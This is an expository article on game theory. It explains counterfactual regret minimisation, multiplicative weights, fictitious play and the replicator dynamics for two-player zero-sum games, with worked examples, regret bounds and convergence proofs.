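# Counterfactual regret minimisation and multiplicative weights in two-player zero-sum games

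## Zero-sum games, regret and why average play reaches equilibrium

Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) and multiplicative weights are two families of algorithms for computing optimal play in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Both run a copy of a simple learning rule for each player, have the copies play each other for thousands or millions of rounds, and after each round shift probability towards the actions that would have given higher payoffs. Multiplicative weights does this by multiplying each action's probability by an exponential of its payoff. As its steps get ever smaller, it becomes the replicator dynamics, a differential equation best known from evolutionary biology. CFR instead uses regret matching, which it runs at every decision point of a game with several moves and hidden cards. CFR is best known for its use in poker. *On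 the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms* (Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) credits the CFR family with the near-optimal solution of heads-up limit Texas hold'em by the program Cepheus and with the superhuman no-limit play of Libratus.

The strategies that the two copies play each round may never converge, but each copy's average strategy approaches optimal play. The proof takes a few lines of algebra.

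### Matrix games and the duality gap

The simplest zero-sum game is a table of numbers. The row player picks a row, the column player picks a column at the same moment, and the column player pays the row player the entry where the two cross. The row player therefore wants large entries and the column player small ones. Take the game A = [[2, −1], [−1, 1]]:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
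| Row 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Row 2 | −1 | 1 |

If the row player always chose row 1, the column player would soon always choose column 2, and the row player would lose 1 a round. So players randomise. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions, x for the row player and y for the column player, and the row player's expected payoff is x·Ay. A best response is a strategy that does as well as possible against a given opponent strategy. It is easy to find because, as von Stengel (2022) explains in *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality*, the payoff of a mixture is a weighted average of the payoffs of its rows. No mixture therefore beats the best single row, and the best-response payoff against y is the largest entry of the vector Ay.

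Suppose the row player plays row 1 with probability p. The row player's average payoff is then 3p − 1 against column 1 and 1 − 2p against column 2. An opponent who knows p will choose the column with the smaller payoff. That smaller payoff is largest at p = 2/5, where both equal 1/5. The table is symmetric, so the same calculation shows that the column player can limit the average loss to 1/5 by playing the same mixture, (2/5, 3/5). The most the row player can guarantee therefore equals the least to which the column player can limit the payoff. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 extends this to every finite zero-sum game. The common amount is the value of the game, and a pair of strategies that secures it is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by deviating.

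Both rows, and every mixture of them, earn 1/5 against the column player's equilibrium strategy (2/5, 3/5). A player whose opponent is at equilibrium therefore gains nothing by switching to its own equilibrium strategy, which is part of why current strategies can fail to settle.

To measure how far a pair (x, y) is from equilibrium, add up what each player could gain by switching to a best response while the other stays put. The current payoff x·Ay cancels from the sum, leaving the duality gap:

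Gap(x, y) = maxᵢ (Ay)ᵢ − minⱼ (xA)ⱼ

Here xA lists the column player's loss from each column against x. The gap is never negative, and it is zero exactly at equilibrium. If both players in the example mix evenly, the two rows earn 0.5 and 0 and the two columns lose 0.5 and 0, so the gap is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. The current payoff is 0.25, and each player could improve on it by 0.25. Work on sequential games usually reports exploitability, which is half the gap (0.25 here), though conventions differ between papers by this factor of two. Both measures are in the units of the game's payoffs, so doubling every entry of the table doubles them and leaves the equilibrium unchanged.

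### Self-play, regret and the theorem

In self-play, a program has access to both strategies and all the payoffs. In round t, the two copies of the rule pick xₜ and yₜ. The row copy then receives the vector Ayₜ, which lists what every row would have earned against yₜ, including rows it played with probability zero. The column copy receives xₜA. Each copy applies its rule to its vector to get a strategy for the next round. Both players update simultaneously here, but many solvers update them in turn.

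Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, studied the same protocol from one side only. They let an arbitrary environment choose the column strategies and asked how the learner's total compares with that of the best fixed strategy in hindsight. The shortfall is the regret. Over T rounds the two regrets are:

Row player: R₁ = maxᵢ Σₜ (Ayₜ)ᵢ − Σₜ xₜ·Ayₜ

Column player: R₂ = Σₜ xₜ·Ayₜ − minⱼ Σₜ (xₜA)ⱼ

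Regret compares a player's payoff with that of the best single strategy held for all T rounds. This benchmark is much less demanding than a best response in every round, which is why a player can achieve small regret against any opponent. Freund and Schapire prove that their multiplicative rule, with n actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, has regret per round of at most √(2 ln n / T) + (ln n)/T.

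Now add the two regrets. The payoff that changed hands appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, and cancels:

R₁ + R₂ = maxᵢ Σₜ (Ayₜ)ᵢ − minⱼ Σₜ (xₜA)ⱼ

Write x̄ and ȳ for the plain averages of the strategies played. Payoffs are linear in each player's strategy, so Σₜ Ayₜ = T·Aȳ and Σₜ xₜA = T·x̄A. The right-hand side is then T times the duality gap of the averages, and

Gap(x̄, ȳ) = (R₁ + R₂) / T

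Zhang, Anagnostides and Sandholm (2026) state the result as this equality in *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence*. It holds for any sequence of strategies, whether or not xₜ and yₜ converge. The cancellation depends on the zero-sum assumption, since in other games the two players' payoffs do not offset each other.

Fictitious play, the oldest rule for such a loop, provides a check. In each round, every player best-responds to the average of the opponent's past choices. Suppose both players in the example start on their first action and play ten rounds. The row player chooses row 1 three times and then row 2 seven times, while the column player chooses column 1 once, column 2 seven times, and column 1 twice more. The row player earns 3 in total and would have earned 4 by always playing row 2, so its regret is 1. The column player loses 3 in total and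 would have had a loss of −1 by always playing column 1, so its regret is 4. The regrets sum to 5, which divided by ten rounds gives 0.5. Computing the gap directly gives the same value. Both average strategies are (0.3, 0.7), the better row earns 0.4 against that mixture, and the better column has a loss of −0.1, so the gap is 0.5.

The gap cannot be negative, so neither can the sum of the regrets, although one player's regret alone can be. The gap is the sum of the row player's shortfall from the value and the column player's, and neither shortfall is negative, so (R₁ + R₂)/T bounds each of them. *Optimistic Online Learning in Symmetric Cone Games* (2025) records this bound for a wider class of games. In the ten-round run, the row player's average strategy guarantees −0.1, which is 0.3 below the value of 0.2, and the column player's average strategy can lose 0.4, which is 0.2 above it.

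The equality also implies the minimax theorem. If some rule makes regret per round tend to zero, then when both players use it, the gap of their average strategies also tends to zero. The most the row player can guarantee must therefore equal the least to which the column player can hold the payoff. Freund and Schapire prove the theorem in nearly this way, but their second player best-responds instead of using a learning rule.

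The number of rounds needed to approximate an equilibrium depends on how fast the sum of the two players' regrets grows. If the sum grows like √T, the gap of the average strategies falls like 1/√T, and ten times the accuracy takes a hundred times the rounds. If the sum stays below a constant, the gap falls like 1/T, and ten times the accuracy takes ten times the rounds. For example, reaching a gap of 0.001 takes a million rounds with a regret sum of exactly √T, but a thousand with a sum of 1. A player can keep regret to order √T against any opponent, whereas keeping the sum bounded requires both players to use rules that make them predictable to each other. For plain averages, 1/T is the best possible worst-case rate.

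### Average, best and last iterates

The theorem covers only the average iterate (x̄, ȳ). An algorithm of this kind also produces two other candidate answers: the last iterate, which is the pair played in the most recent round, and the best iterate, which is the pair with the smallest gap so far.

In the example, fictitious play uses a single row against a single column every round, and the four possible pairs have gaps of 3, 2, 2 and 3. The gaps of the last and best iterates therefore never fall below 2, however long the run, while the gap of the average goes to zero. Over the ten rounds above, the pairs played had an average gap of 2.3, while the averaged strategies had a gap of 0.5. *Thompson Sampling for Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2026) gives the matching identity for current play. The total gap of the pairs played equals the sum of the two players' dynamic regrets, which compare each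 round's strategy with a best response to the opponent's strategy in that round. The gap of the average depends instead on ordinary regret, which can be small even when dynamic regret is huge.

Convergence of the last iterate does imply convergence of the plain average, because the gap is a convex function and so the gap of an average is at most the average of the gaps. The average may converge more slowly, because a bad first round stays in it with weight 1/T. Nguyen and colleagues point to benchmark games on which the best and last iterates converge substantially faster than the average. Finding the best iterate takes almost no extra computation in the simultaneous loop, since the program computes Ayₜ and xₜA anyway and the gap is the largest entry of one minus the smallest entry of the other.

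If the last iterate's gap goes to zero, its strategies get arbitrarily close to the set of equilibria, but in a game with many equilibria they might drift along that set forever. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat convergence to a single equilibrium as a separate property that needs its own proof. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (2026) constructs zero-sum games in which the averages of fictitious play also approach the equilibrium set without converging to a single equilibrium, however the players break ties. The 2-by-2 example has only one equilibrium, so approaching the set means converging to that equilibrium.

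### Why iterate at all

A zero-sum game can also be written as a linear program, which maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints. In von Stengel's formulation, the row player chooses a distribution x over rows and the largest number u such that x earns an expected payoff of at least u against every column. The column player's problem is the dual program and has the same optimal value. A standard solver returns an exact solution without averaging.

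Worst-case complexity is not the objection to linear programming either. Leonid Khachiyan's ellipsoid method has long solved linear programs in polynomial time, but its number of steps depends on how many digits the data have. *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, by Huiberts, describes the strongly polynomial algorithm that OpenAI found in November 2026, whose number of steps does not depend on the digits.

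Large games require too much memory for a general solver. A game with a million actions per player has 10¹² payoffs, which take about eight terabytes in double precision, and the solver also needs working space for its systems of equations. The self-play loop needs only a few vectors of a million numbers and the products Ayₜ and xₜA, which a program can often compute from the rules of the game without storing the table. In sequential games such as poker, the table is too large to write down, because a pure strategy has to specify an action for every situation that could arise. Freund and Schapire gave size as a reason for learning to play in 1996. They also noted that the payoffs may be unknown and that the opponent may be weak enough to beat by more than the value of the game, but these reasons matter less for solvers.

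The idea of iterating is almost as old as linear programming itself. Brown (1949), in *Some Notes on Computation of Games Solutions*, a six-page memorandum for the RAND Corporation, proposed systems of differential and difference equations whose steady states solve a game. Fictitious play came out of this work. Berger (2007), in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, points out that Brown had the players update in turn and that the later literature drifted to simultaneous updates, mostly without comment. Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that the method converges to the value in every zero-sum game under either order, and remarked that the alternating version seemed faster in numerical examples. (Outside zero-sum games it can fail: Lloyd Shapley found a 3-by-3 game in which the averages never converge.)

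Robinson's proof, by induction on the size of the table, gives a very slow rate, of order t^(−1/(m+n−2)) after t rounds for an m-by-n game. Fictitious play looked faster in practice. In rock-paper-scissors, if both players start alike, they repeat each action in longer and longer runs, and the formulas in Wang (2025), *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, give a gap of 4/(9k), or 4/(3√t), after t = 9k² rounds. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that fictitious play always achieves the rate 1/√t. Daskalakis and Pan refuted this in 2014, but their counterexample needed an adversary to break ties. Wang refuted it without that adversary, using a 10-by-10 game built from three coupled copies of rock-paper-scissors, in which no ties occur after the first round and the gap falls only like t^(−1/3).

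Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) proved in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* that no single polynomial rate holds for fictitious play on all games, and checked the proof by computer in the Lean language. For every integer k ≥ 2, there is a game with (k+1)² − 5 actions per player on which the gap falls like t^(−1/k), again without ties after the opening move. By the theorem above, the players' total regret in that game grows like t^(1−1/k), which for large k is barely slower than t.

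Fictitious play is called "follow the leader" in online learning because it puts all its probability on whichever action has done best so far, even when the lead is tiny. In *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, Arora, Hazan and Kale call multiplicative weights a soft version of it. Multiplicative weights gives more weight to actions that have done better but keeps some on the others.

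## The multiplicative weights update and its learning rate

Fictitious play moves all of a player's probability at once, whereas multiplicative weights changes every probability a little each round. Write gₜ for the vector of payoffs that a player's actions earn in round t. For the row player this is Ayₜ, and for the column player it is −xₜA, because losses are negative payoffs. The row player's next strategy is

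xₜ₊₁(i) = xₜ(i) · exp(η gₜ(i)) / Zₜ, where Zₜ = Σⱼ xₜ(j) · exp(η gₜ(j)),

and the column player treats yₜ in the same way. Dividing by Zₜ makes the probabilities sum to one. The positive number η is the learning rate, which the user has to choose. Play normally starts from the uniform strategy.

In the game A = [[2, −1], [−1, 1]], start both players at (0.5, 0.5) with η = 0.5. The rows earn 0.5 and 0, so the rule multiplies the probability of row 1 by e^0.25 ≈ 1.284 and that of row 2 by 1. After renormalising, the row player is at about (0.56, 0.44). The columns lose 0.5 and 0, so column 1 shrinks by a factor of e^−0.25 ≈ 0.779 and the column player moves to (0.44, 0.56). A second round of the same arithmetic gives the last line of this table:

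| Round | Row player | Payoffs of the rows | Column player | Losses of the columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.500, 0.500) | 0.500, 0.000 | (0.500, 0.500) | 0.500, 0.000 |
| 2 | (0.562, 0.438) | 0.313, 0.124 | (0.438, 0.562) | 0.687, −0.124 |
| 3 | (0.585, 0.415) | 0.025, 0.316 | (0.342, 0.658) | 0.756, −0.171 |

The equilibrium strategy is (0.4, 0.6) for both players, so the row player has moved away from it twice. Row 1 earns more as long as the column player chooses column 1 more than 40% of the time. By round 3 the column player has overshot to 34%, so row 2 earns more and the row player shifts back toward it. The current strategies keep circling like this, which is why the guarantees below concern averages.

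If the player starts from the uniform strategy, unrolling the recursion shows that xₜ₊₁(i) is proportional to exp(η Gₜ(i)), where Gₜ(i) is the total that action i would have earned in rounds 1 to t. The strategy depends only on differences between these totals, so adding a constant to every payoff does not change it. As η goes to zero the strategy stays uniform, and as η goes to infinity the rule becomes fictitious play.

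### From weighted voting to games

The rule comes from a prediction problem. In *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, Littlestone and Warmuth (1992) considered a pool of N algorithms that each predict a yes-or-no label, and a master algorithm that goes with the weighted majority. When the master is wrong, it multiplies the weight of every algorithm that was wrong by a fixed β between 0 and 1. Setting β = 0 gives the older Halving Algorithm, which removes an algorithm at its first error. If some algorithm in the pool never errs, the master then makes at most log₂ N mistakes, but if they all err at some point, the pool ends up empty. With β above zero, every algorithm stays in the pool, and the master makes at most a constant times (log N + m) mistakes, where m is the number made by the best algorithm.

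Arora and colleagues point out that a deterministic vote can make about twice as many mistakes as the best predictor, and that the factor of two disappears if the master instead follows a predictor drawn at random in proportion to its weight. Mixed strategies provide this randomisation in games.

*A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1997) allowed any loss r between 0 and 1, instead of only right or wrong, and multiplied each weight by β^r. Freund and Schapire named the algorithm Hedge, and with β = e^−η it is the exponential rule above. Their paper on repeated games applied it with one weight for each row of the game matrix. The later journal article, *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (1999), analysed the same method using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution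 is from another, and gave bounds that hold against any opponent after any finite number of rounds.

The update does not have to be exactly exponential. Freund and Schapire showed that their 1997 analysis holds, with minor changes, for any factor between β^r and 1 − (1 − β)r. The upper end of that range is the linear form of the rule, which multiplies a probability by 1 + η·payoff instead of exp(η·payoff). Arora and colleagues use the linear form in their survey, with payoffs between −1 and 1 and η at most 1/2. In the first round of the example, it gives a factor of 1.25 instead of 1.284, and the row player moves to 0.556 instead of 0.562. The linear form has a better guarantee in some applications, such as packing and covering problems in linear programming. The two forms work about equally well for solving games, but the linear weights cannot be recovered from the totals Gₜ, because two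 payoffs of 1/2 multiply a weight by (1 + η/2)², while a single payoff of 1 multiplies it by 1 + η. Everything below uses the exponential form.

### The regret bound

The proof tracks the sum of the weights, Wₜ = Σᵢ exp(η Gₜ(i)), which starts at W₀ = n for n actions. The only outside result it needs is Hoeffding's lemma: if a random variable X lies between 0 and 1, then ln E[exp(ηX)] ≤ η E[X] + η²/8. The version here, for payoffs between 0 and 1, follows the textbook *Prediction, Learning, and Games* by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, who state it for losses.

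Because xₜ(i) is the share of action i in Wₜ₋₁, the ratio Wₜ/Wₜ₋₁ equals Σᵢ xₜ(i) exp(η gₜ(i)). That is the average of exp(η·payoff) under the player's own strategy, so Hoeffding's lemma gives

ln(Wₜ/Wₜ₋₁) ≤ η xₜ·gₜ + η²/8.

Adding this up over T rounds bounds the final weight from above:

ln W_T − ln n ≤ η Σₜ xₜ·gₜ + η²T/8.

The final weight is also at least as large as its largest term, so ln W_T ≥ η maxᵢ G_T(i). Putting the two together and dividing by η leaves

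R ≤ (ln n)/η + ηT/8,

where R is the player's regret. Nothing in the argument restricts how the opponent picks the payoffs. The bound is smallest at η = √(8 ln n / T), where it equals √((T ln n)/2). This is half the leading term of the bound that Freund and Schapire proved in 1996. Against arbitrary payoffs it cannot be improved in general, since Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that the best achievable worst-case regret approaches this very expression for some losses.

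To turn regret into rounds, recall that the gap of the average strategies is the sum of the two regrets divided by T. If each player has n actions, the gap is at most √(2 ln n / T). A gap of 0.01 is therefore certain after 20,000 · ln n rounds:

| Actions per player | Rounds that guarantee a gap of 0.01 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 46,000 |
| 1,000 | 138,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 276,000 |

The learning rate is 0.02 in every line, twice the target gap. Increasing the number of actions from a thousand to a million only doubles the number of rounds, although each round takes more computation.

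In theory, the players need fewer rounds if one best-responds to the other's current strategy, as in the game-solving proofs of Freund and Schapire and of Arora and colleagues. A player who best-responds every round cannot have positive regret, so only the other player's regret needs a bound. With the sharp constant, this cuts the number of rounds to a quarter, or about 35,000 for a thousand actions. Published constants vary a good deal. Arora and colleagues state 4 ln(n)/ε² rounds for error ε, eight times as many.

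### The same rule as an optimisation problem

Follow-the-regularised-leader is a general recipe for online learning. Each round, the player picks the strategy that maximises the payoff accumulated so far plus a bonus, the regulariser, which rewards staying away from extreme strategies. Multiplicative weights is the case where the bonus is entropy, H(x) = −Σᵢ x(i) ln x(i), divided by η. Entropy is zero for a pure strategy and reaches its maximum, ln n, at the uniform one. The player then maximises

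x·Gₜ + H(x)/η.

To find the maximiser, let p(i) = exp(η Gₜ(i))/Wₜ be the strategy that multiplicative weights would play, and substitute η Gₜ(i) = ln p(i) + ln Wₜ. The objective becomes

(1/η) · [ln Wₜ − Σᵢ x(i) ln(x(i)/p(i))].

The sum on the right is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of x from p, written KL(x‖p). It is never negative and is zero only when x = p, so p is the unique maximiser. The derivation also explains the two terms of the regret bound. (ln n)/η is the largest bonus the regulariser can add, and ηT/8 bounds how much the player loses over T rounds because each strategy is one round behind the payoffs.

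Mirror descent reaches the rule by another route. Instead of looking back at all past payoffs, it takes one step from the current strategy, choosing the x that maximises

η x·gₜ − KL(x‖xₜ).

The player maximises the payoff against the latest vector minus a penalty for moving away from xₜ. The same substitution gives the update at the start of this section. If squared Euclidean distance replaced the divergence, mirror descent would be gradient ascent with a projection back onto the set of probability distributions.

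This view yields a second proof of the regret bound. For any fixed strategy u, the update changes the divergence by

KL(u‖xₜ₊₁) − KL(u‖xₜ) ≤ −η(u·gₜ − xₜ·gₜ) + η²/8.

So whenever u would have earned over η/8 more than the current strategy, the player moves closer to u. Summing over the rounds bounds the regret against u by KL(u‖x₁)/η + ηT/8. Starting from the uniform strategy makes the divergence at most ln n, which recovers the earlier bound, but starting from a good guess at the equilibrium makes the divergence smaller. Arora and colleagues give this argument for the linear rule and extend it to players who may use only some of the distributions.

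Both derivations also show why every action keeps positive probability. The slope of the entropy is infinite where a probability reaches zero, so moving a small enough amount of probability onto an unused action always raises the entropy bonus by more than it lowers the payoff. The exponential form gives the same result because the exponential of a finite total is positive. An action that starts at exactly zero stays there whatever it would earn, so the starting strategy must give every action positive probability. Rounding can also turn a probability into zero, but a program that stores the totals Gₜ instead of the probabilities avoids this. Probabilities can still become extremely small. With η = 0.5, an action whose total is 100 below the highest total has a probability of about 10⁻²², and it has to make up most of that deficit before the player uses it noticeably again. Gradient ascent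 with projection, by contrast, can reduce an action's probability to exactly zero and raise it again later.

### What goes wrong when η is too small or too large

Syrgkanis and colleagues prove in *Fast Convergence of Regularized Learning in Games* (2015) that no fixed η is safe against an opponent who best-responds to the current strategy. Their proof uses two small games, and calculating the regret in each shows what the two terms of the bound measure.

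In the game [[1, 0], [0, 1]], the row player wants to match the column. Starting from an even split, the row player earns 1/2, tilts towards the row that just paid, meets the other column, earns 1/(1 + e^η), and is back at an even split. Over an even number of rounds T, either row alone would have earned T/2, and the regret is (T/4)·(e^η − 1)/(e^η + 1). For small η that is almost exactly ηT/8. The other game has a single column, with payoffs 1 and 0, so the only thing to learn is to play row 1. The regret is the total probability left on row 2 while the player learns this, which for long runs and small η is almost exactly (ln 2)/η. For T = 10,000 the numbers are:

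| η | Regret in the matching game | Regret in the one-column game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.3 | 693 |
| 0.0235 (optimal for the bound) | 29.4 | 29.7 |
| 0.5 | 612 | 1.6 |

A small learning rate η makes a player slow to respond to evidence, while a large one makes it overreact to noise. Since the player can't know in advance whether the payoff differences it sees are real or noise, the best regret bound a fixed η can guarantee over T rounds is of order √T.

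The tuned value in the middle row is a compromise, and its regret is unnecessarily high when the game is easy. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) proves that, for any number M of actions, a constant η tuned to the horizon T still suffers regret of order √(T log M) when one action is always best by the full range of payoffs, even though a few dozen rounds would be enough to identify that action.

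The constant rate causes the high regret on the one-column game above. A rate that falls as √(8 ln 2 / t) gives a total regret of about 0.8 on that game, compared with 29.7 for the tuned constant.

### Horizon, payoff range and schedules

The optimal η depends on the number of rounds T, which the user may not know in advance. Stopping early leaves the player under-trained, and running longer has limited benefit. With η fixed, the upper bound on the gap is 2(ln n)/(ηT) + η/4, which stays above η/4 however large T becomes.

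One remedy is the doubling trick. The player runs in periods, each twice as long as the last, and starts each one from uniform weights with a newly tuned η. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that this multiplies the regret bound by about 3.41. Some of this increase is avoidable, because the player has to relearn the weights in each period, and *Adaptive Hedge* (2011) notes that changing the rate every round avoids this. The decreasing schedule ηₜ = √(8 ln n / t) multiplies the bound by only 2, plus a small constant. The number of rounds needed grows with the square of these factors, so for a thousand actions and a gap of 0.01 it rises from 138,000 to about 550,000 with the decreasing schedule and 1.6 million with doubling.

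The usual update for a fixed η, which multiplies the old probabilities by exp(ηₜ gₜ), causes a problem when the rate decreases, because each payoff permanently keeps the rate from the round it arrived in. With a rate proportional to 1/√t, the payoffs of round 1 then count a hundred times as much as those of round 10,000. *Fast EXP3 Algorithms* (2025) warns that this prevents proper control of the regret in the related setting where a player sees only the payoff of the action it chose. Recomputing the strategy from the total payoffs each round, as exp(ηₜ₊₁ Gₜ(i)) renormalised, avoids the problem by applying the new rate to all payoffs. With a changing rate, the follow-the-regularised-leader derivation gives the recomputed version, while the mirror descent derivation gives the one that overweights early rounds.

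η also depends on the range of the payoffs. Multiplying every payoff by 100 has the same effect as multiplying η by 100, so a rate that works for a poker game scored in dollars is far too large for the same game scored in cents. If payoffs span a range ρ, the best rate is √(8 ln n / T)/ρ, the regret bound grows by a factor of ρ, and the number of rounds for a given gap grows by ρ². The running example has ρ = 3, so a gap of 0.01 needs about 125,000 rounds and a rate of 0.0022, far below the 0.5 used above to make the movement visible. Regret matching has no learning rate, so it avoids this tuning.

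Setting η from the payoff range can make it needlessly small, because one rare outcome with an enormous payoff lowers η for the whole run, even if payoffs in ordinary rounds differ very little. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi therefore analyse a rate of about √(ln n / Vₜ₋₁), where Vₜ₋₁ is the sum of the variances of the payoffs under the player's own strategy in past rounds. Regret is then of order √(V ln n), where V is the same sum over all rounds, though the rate still needs a cap that depends on the largest possible payoff.

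AdaHedge, which de Rooij and colleagues analyse in *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (2013), does not need the cap. Hoeffding's lemma bounds the gap between (1/η) ln Zₜ and the payoff xₜ·gₜ by η/8 per round, which is a worst case. AdaHedge adds up the actual gaps and sets the next rate to ln n divided by the running total. The rate starts at infinity, so the player begins by following the leader, and it falls only as the total grows. Doubling every payoff doubles the total and halves the rate, so the strategies stay the same.

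Tuning the learning rate has limited benefit when both players use plain multiplicative weights. In *Hedging in games* (2020), Chen and Peng proved that for every large T and every fixed η there is a game with two actions per player in which, starting from (0.4, 0.6), at least one player has regret of order √T at some point between rounds T and T + √T. So the players' predictability to each other does not guarantee each of them much smaller regret than they could achieve against an adversary. The theorem does not give a lower bound on the gap, because the gap depends on the sum of the two players' regrets and the other player's regret may be negative.

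## Replicator dynamics and why multiplicative weights circles the equilibrium

As the learning rate η shrinks, the jumps of multiplicative weights merge into a smooth path that follows a differential equation. In one round, the rule multiplies the probability of row i by exp(η(Ay)ᵢ)/Z. For small η the numerator is about 1 + η(Ay)ᵢ. The denominator averages such terms under x, so it is about 1 + η x·Ay. The ratio is 1 + η[(Ay)ᵢ − x·Ay], up to terms of order η². If each round counts as η units of time, then dividing the change by η and letting η go to zero gives the replicator dynamics:

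dx(i)/dt = x(i) · [(Ay)ᵢ − x·Ay]

dy(j)/dt = y(j) · [x·Ay − (xA)ⱼ]

An action's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the player's average payoff. Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker introduced this equation in 1978 to model natural selection. In their model, x(i) is the fraction of a population that inherits strategy i, and the payoff is the rate at which carriers of that strategy multiply. Each group's share therefore grows at the group's own rate minus the population average. A year later Taylor extended the model to two types of player, which a matrix game with separate row and column players needs. *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) credits Aldo Rustichini with first noticing, for a single learner, that multiplicative weights leads to the same equation.

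### The conserved divergence

Suppose the game has a fully mixed equilibrium (x\*, y\*), one that gives every action positive probability. Measure the distance from equilibrium to current play by adding two Kullback–Leibler divergences:

D = KL(x\*‖x) + KL(y\*‖y)

Only the logarithms of x and y change over time, and the replicator equation gives their rates of change directly:

d/dt KL(x\*‖x) = −Σᵢ x\*(i) [(Ay)ᵢ − x·Ay] = x·Ay − x\*·Ay

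d/dt KL(y\*‖y) = −Σⱼ y\*(j) [x·Ay − (xA)ⱼ] = x·Ay\* − x·Ay

The payoff x·Ay cancels from the sum, leaving

dD/dt = x·Ay\* − x\*·Ay.

Every row that x\* uses earns the value of the game against y\*. Since x\* uses every row, x·Ay\* equals the value for every x. By the same reasoning, x\*·Ay equals the value for every y. So dD/dt = 0, and the divergence stays at its starting value. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) credits this result to Ethan Akin and Viktor Losert.

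In the game [[2, −1], [−1, 1]], let p be the probability of row 1 and q that of column 1. Both are 0.4 at equilibrium. The log-odds u = ln(p/(1 − p)) and v = ln(q/(1 − q)) obey

du/dt = 5q − 2 and dv/dt = 2 − 5p.

If play starts from an even split, D is 0.040 and play follows a closed loop, with p and q each ranging from 0.27 to 0.54. Small loops take about 2π/1.2 ≈ 5.2 units of time.

### Recurrence in larger games

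With two actions each, a constant D confines play to a closed curve, so it returns to its starting point. With three actions each, there are four independent log-odds, so play can move on a three-dimensional surface even though D is constant. In 2002, Yuzuru Sato, Eizo Akiyama and Doyne Farmer found chaotic paths in simulations of games of the rock-paper-scissors type, including zero-sum ones.

Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove that, when the game has a fully mixed equilibrium, almost every path nevertheless returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often, a property called Poincaré recurrence. Georgios Piliouras and Jeff Shamma had proved this for the replicator dynamics in 2014. The later theorem covers every smooth version of follow-the-regularised-leader, even if the two players use different regularisers. Poincaré's 1890 theorem has two conditions, both easiest to see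 in payoff space, where the coordinates are the differences between the cumulative payoffs of a player's actions. For multiplicative weights starting from uniform, these differences are the log-odds.

First, the flow preserves volume. A small region of starting points may stretch and fold as the points move, but its volume stays the same, because the speed of each of a player's coordinates depends only on the opponent's strategy. In the example, du/dt contains no u and dv/dt contains no v. The divergence of the flow adds up how much each coordinate's speed depends on that coordinate, so it is zero. By Liouville's formula, the divergence is the rate at which volume changes.

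The argument also needs the orbits to be bounded. If some probability went to zero, D would go to infinity, because x\* and y\* put positive weight on every action. Since D is constant, all probabilities stay bounded away from zero and all log-odds stay bounded.

The images of the blob at times 1, 2, 3 and so on all have the same volume and lie in a region of finite volume. Poincaré's argument is that two of them must therefore overlap, say those at times 5 and 12. Running the flow backwards for 5 units shows that the image at time 7 overlaps the original blob, so at least one point that started in the blob is back in it at time 7. A refinement of the argument shows that almost every point in the blob returns.

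Skoulakis, Fiez and colleagues (2020) prove in *Evolutionary Game Theory Squared* that recurrence also holds for a class of games whose payoffs change in response to play.

### Why the average converges at rate 1/T

Integrating the replicator equation from time 0 to time T gives, for every row i,

ln x(i) at time T − ln x(i) at time 0 = ∫(Ay)ᵢ dt − ∫ x·Ay dt.

The maximum of the right-hand side over i is the player's regret. A probability cannot exceed 1, so from a uniform start over n actions the regret is at most ln n at any time, against any opponent. Two such players have a total regret of at most 2 ln n, so the duality gap of the average strategies is at most 2(ln n)/T. Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that for other regularisers too, the total regret stays bounded by the difference between the regulariser's largest and smallest values.

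If the orbit is a closed loop, every probability returns to its starting value after a full lap. By the formula, both players' regrets are then zero, so the average over the lap is exactly an equilibrium.

A computer can only approximate the differential equation in discrete steps, so this 1/T rate does not carry over directly. Covering T units of time takes T/η rounds, and the discrete rule's regret bound grows by an extra η/8 per round to account for the error of moving in finite steps. That error also changes the path of play.

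### Finite steps spiral outwards

Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, prove that, in games with a fully mixed equilibrium, the divergence never falls from one round to the next. The proof is short. After one step, the row player's part of D has changed by

−Σᵢ x\*(i) ln(xₜ₊₁(i)/xₜ(i)) = ln Zₓ − η x\*·Ay,

and the column player's part by ln Z_y + η x·Ay\*. Here Zₓ and Z_y are the factors that renormalise the two strategies. The terms x\*·Ay and x·Ay\* both equal the value of the game, so they cancel:

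Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = ln Zₓ + ln Z_y

The logarithm is concave, so the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. This gives ln Zₓ ≥ η x·Ay and ln Z_y ≥ −η x·Ay, so ln Zₓ + ln Z_y ≥ 0. The sum is zero only if all rows earn the same and all columns lose the same, which for fully mixed strategies means that play is at equilibrium. From any other starting point, D rises in every round. For small η, the rise is about η²/2 times the sum of the variances of the two players' payoffs, each taken under that player's own strategy.

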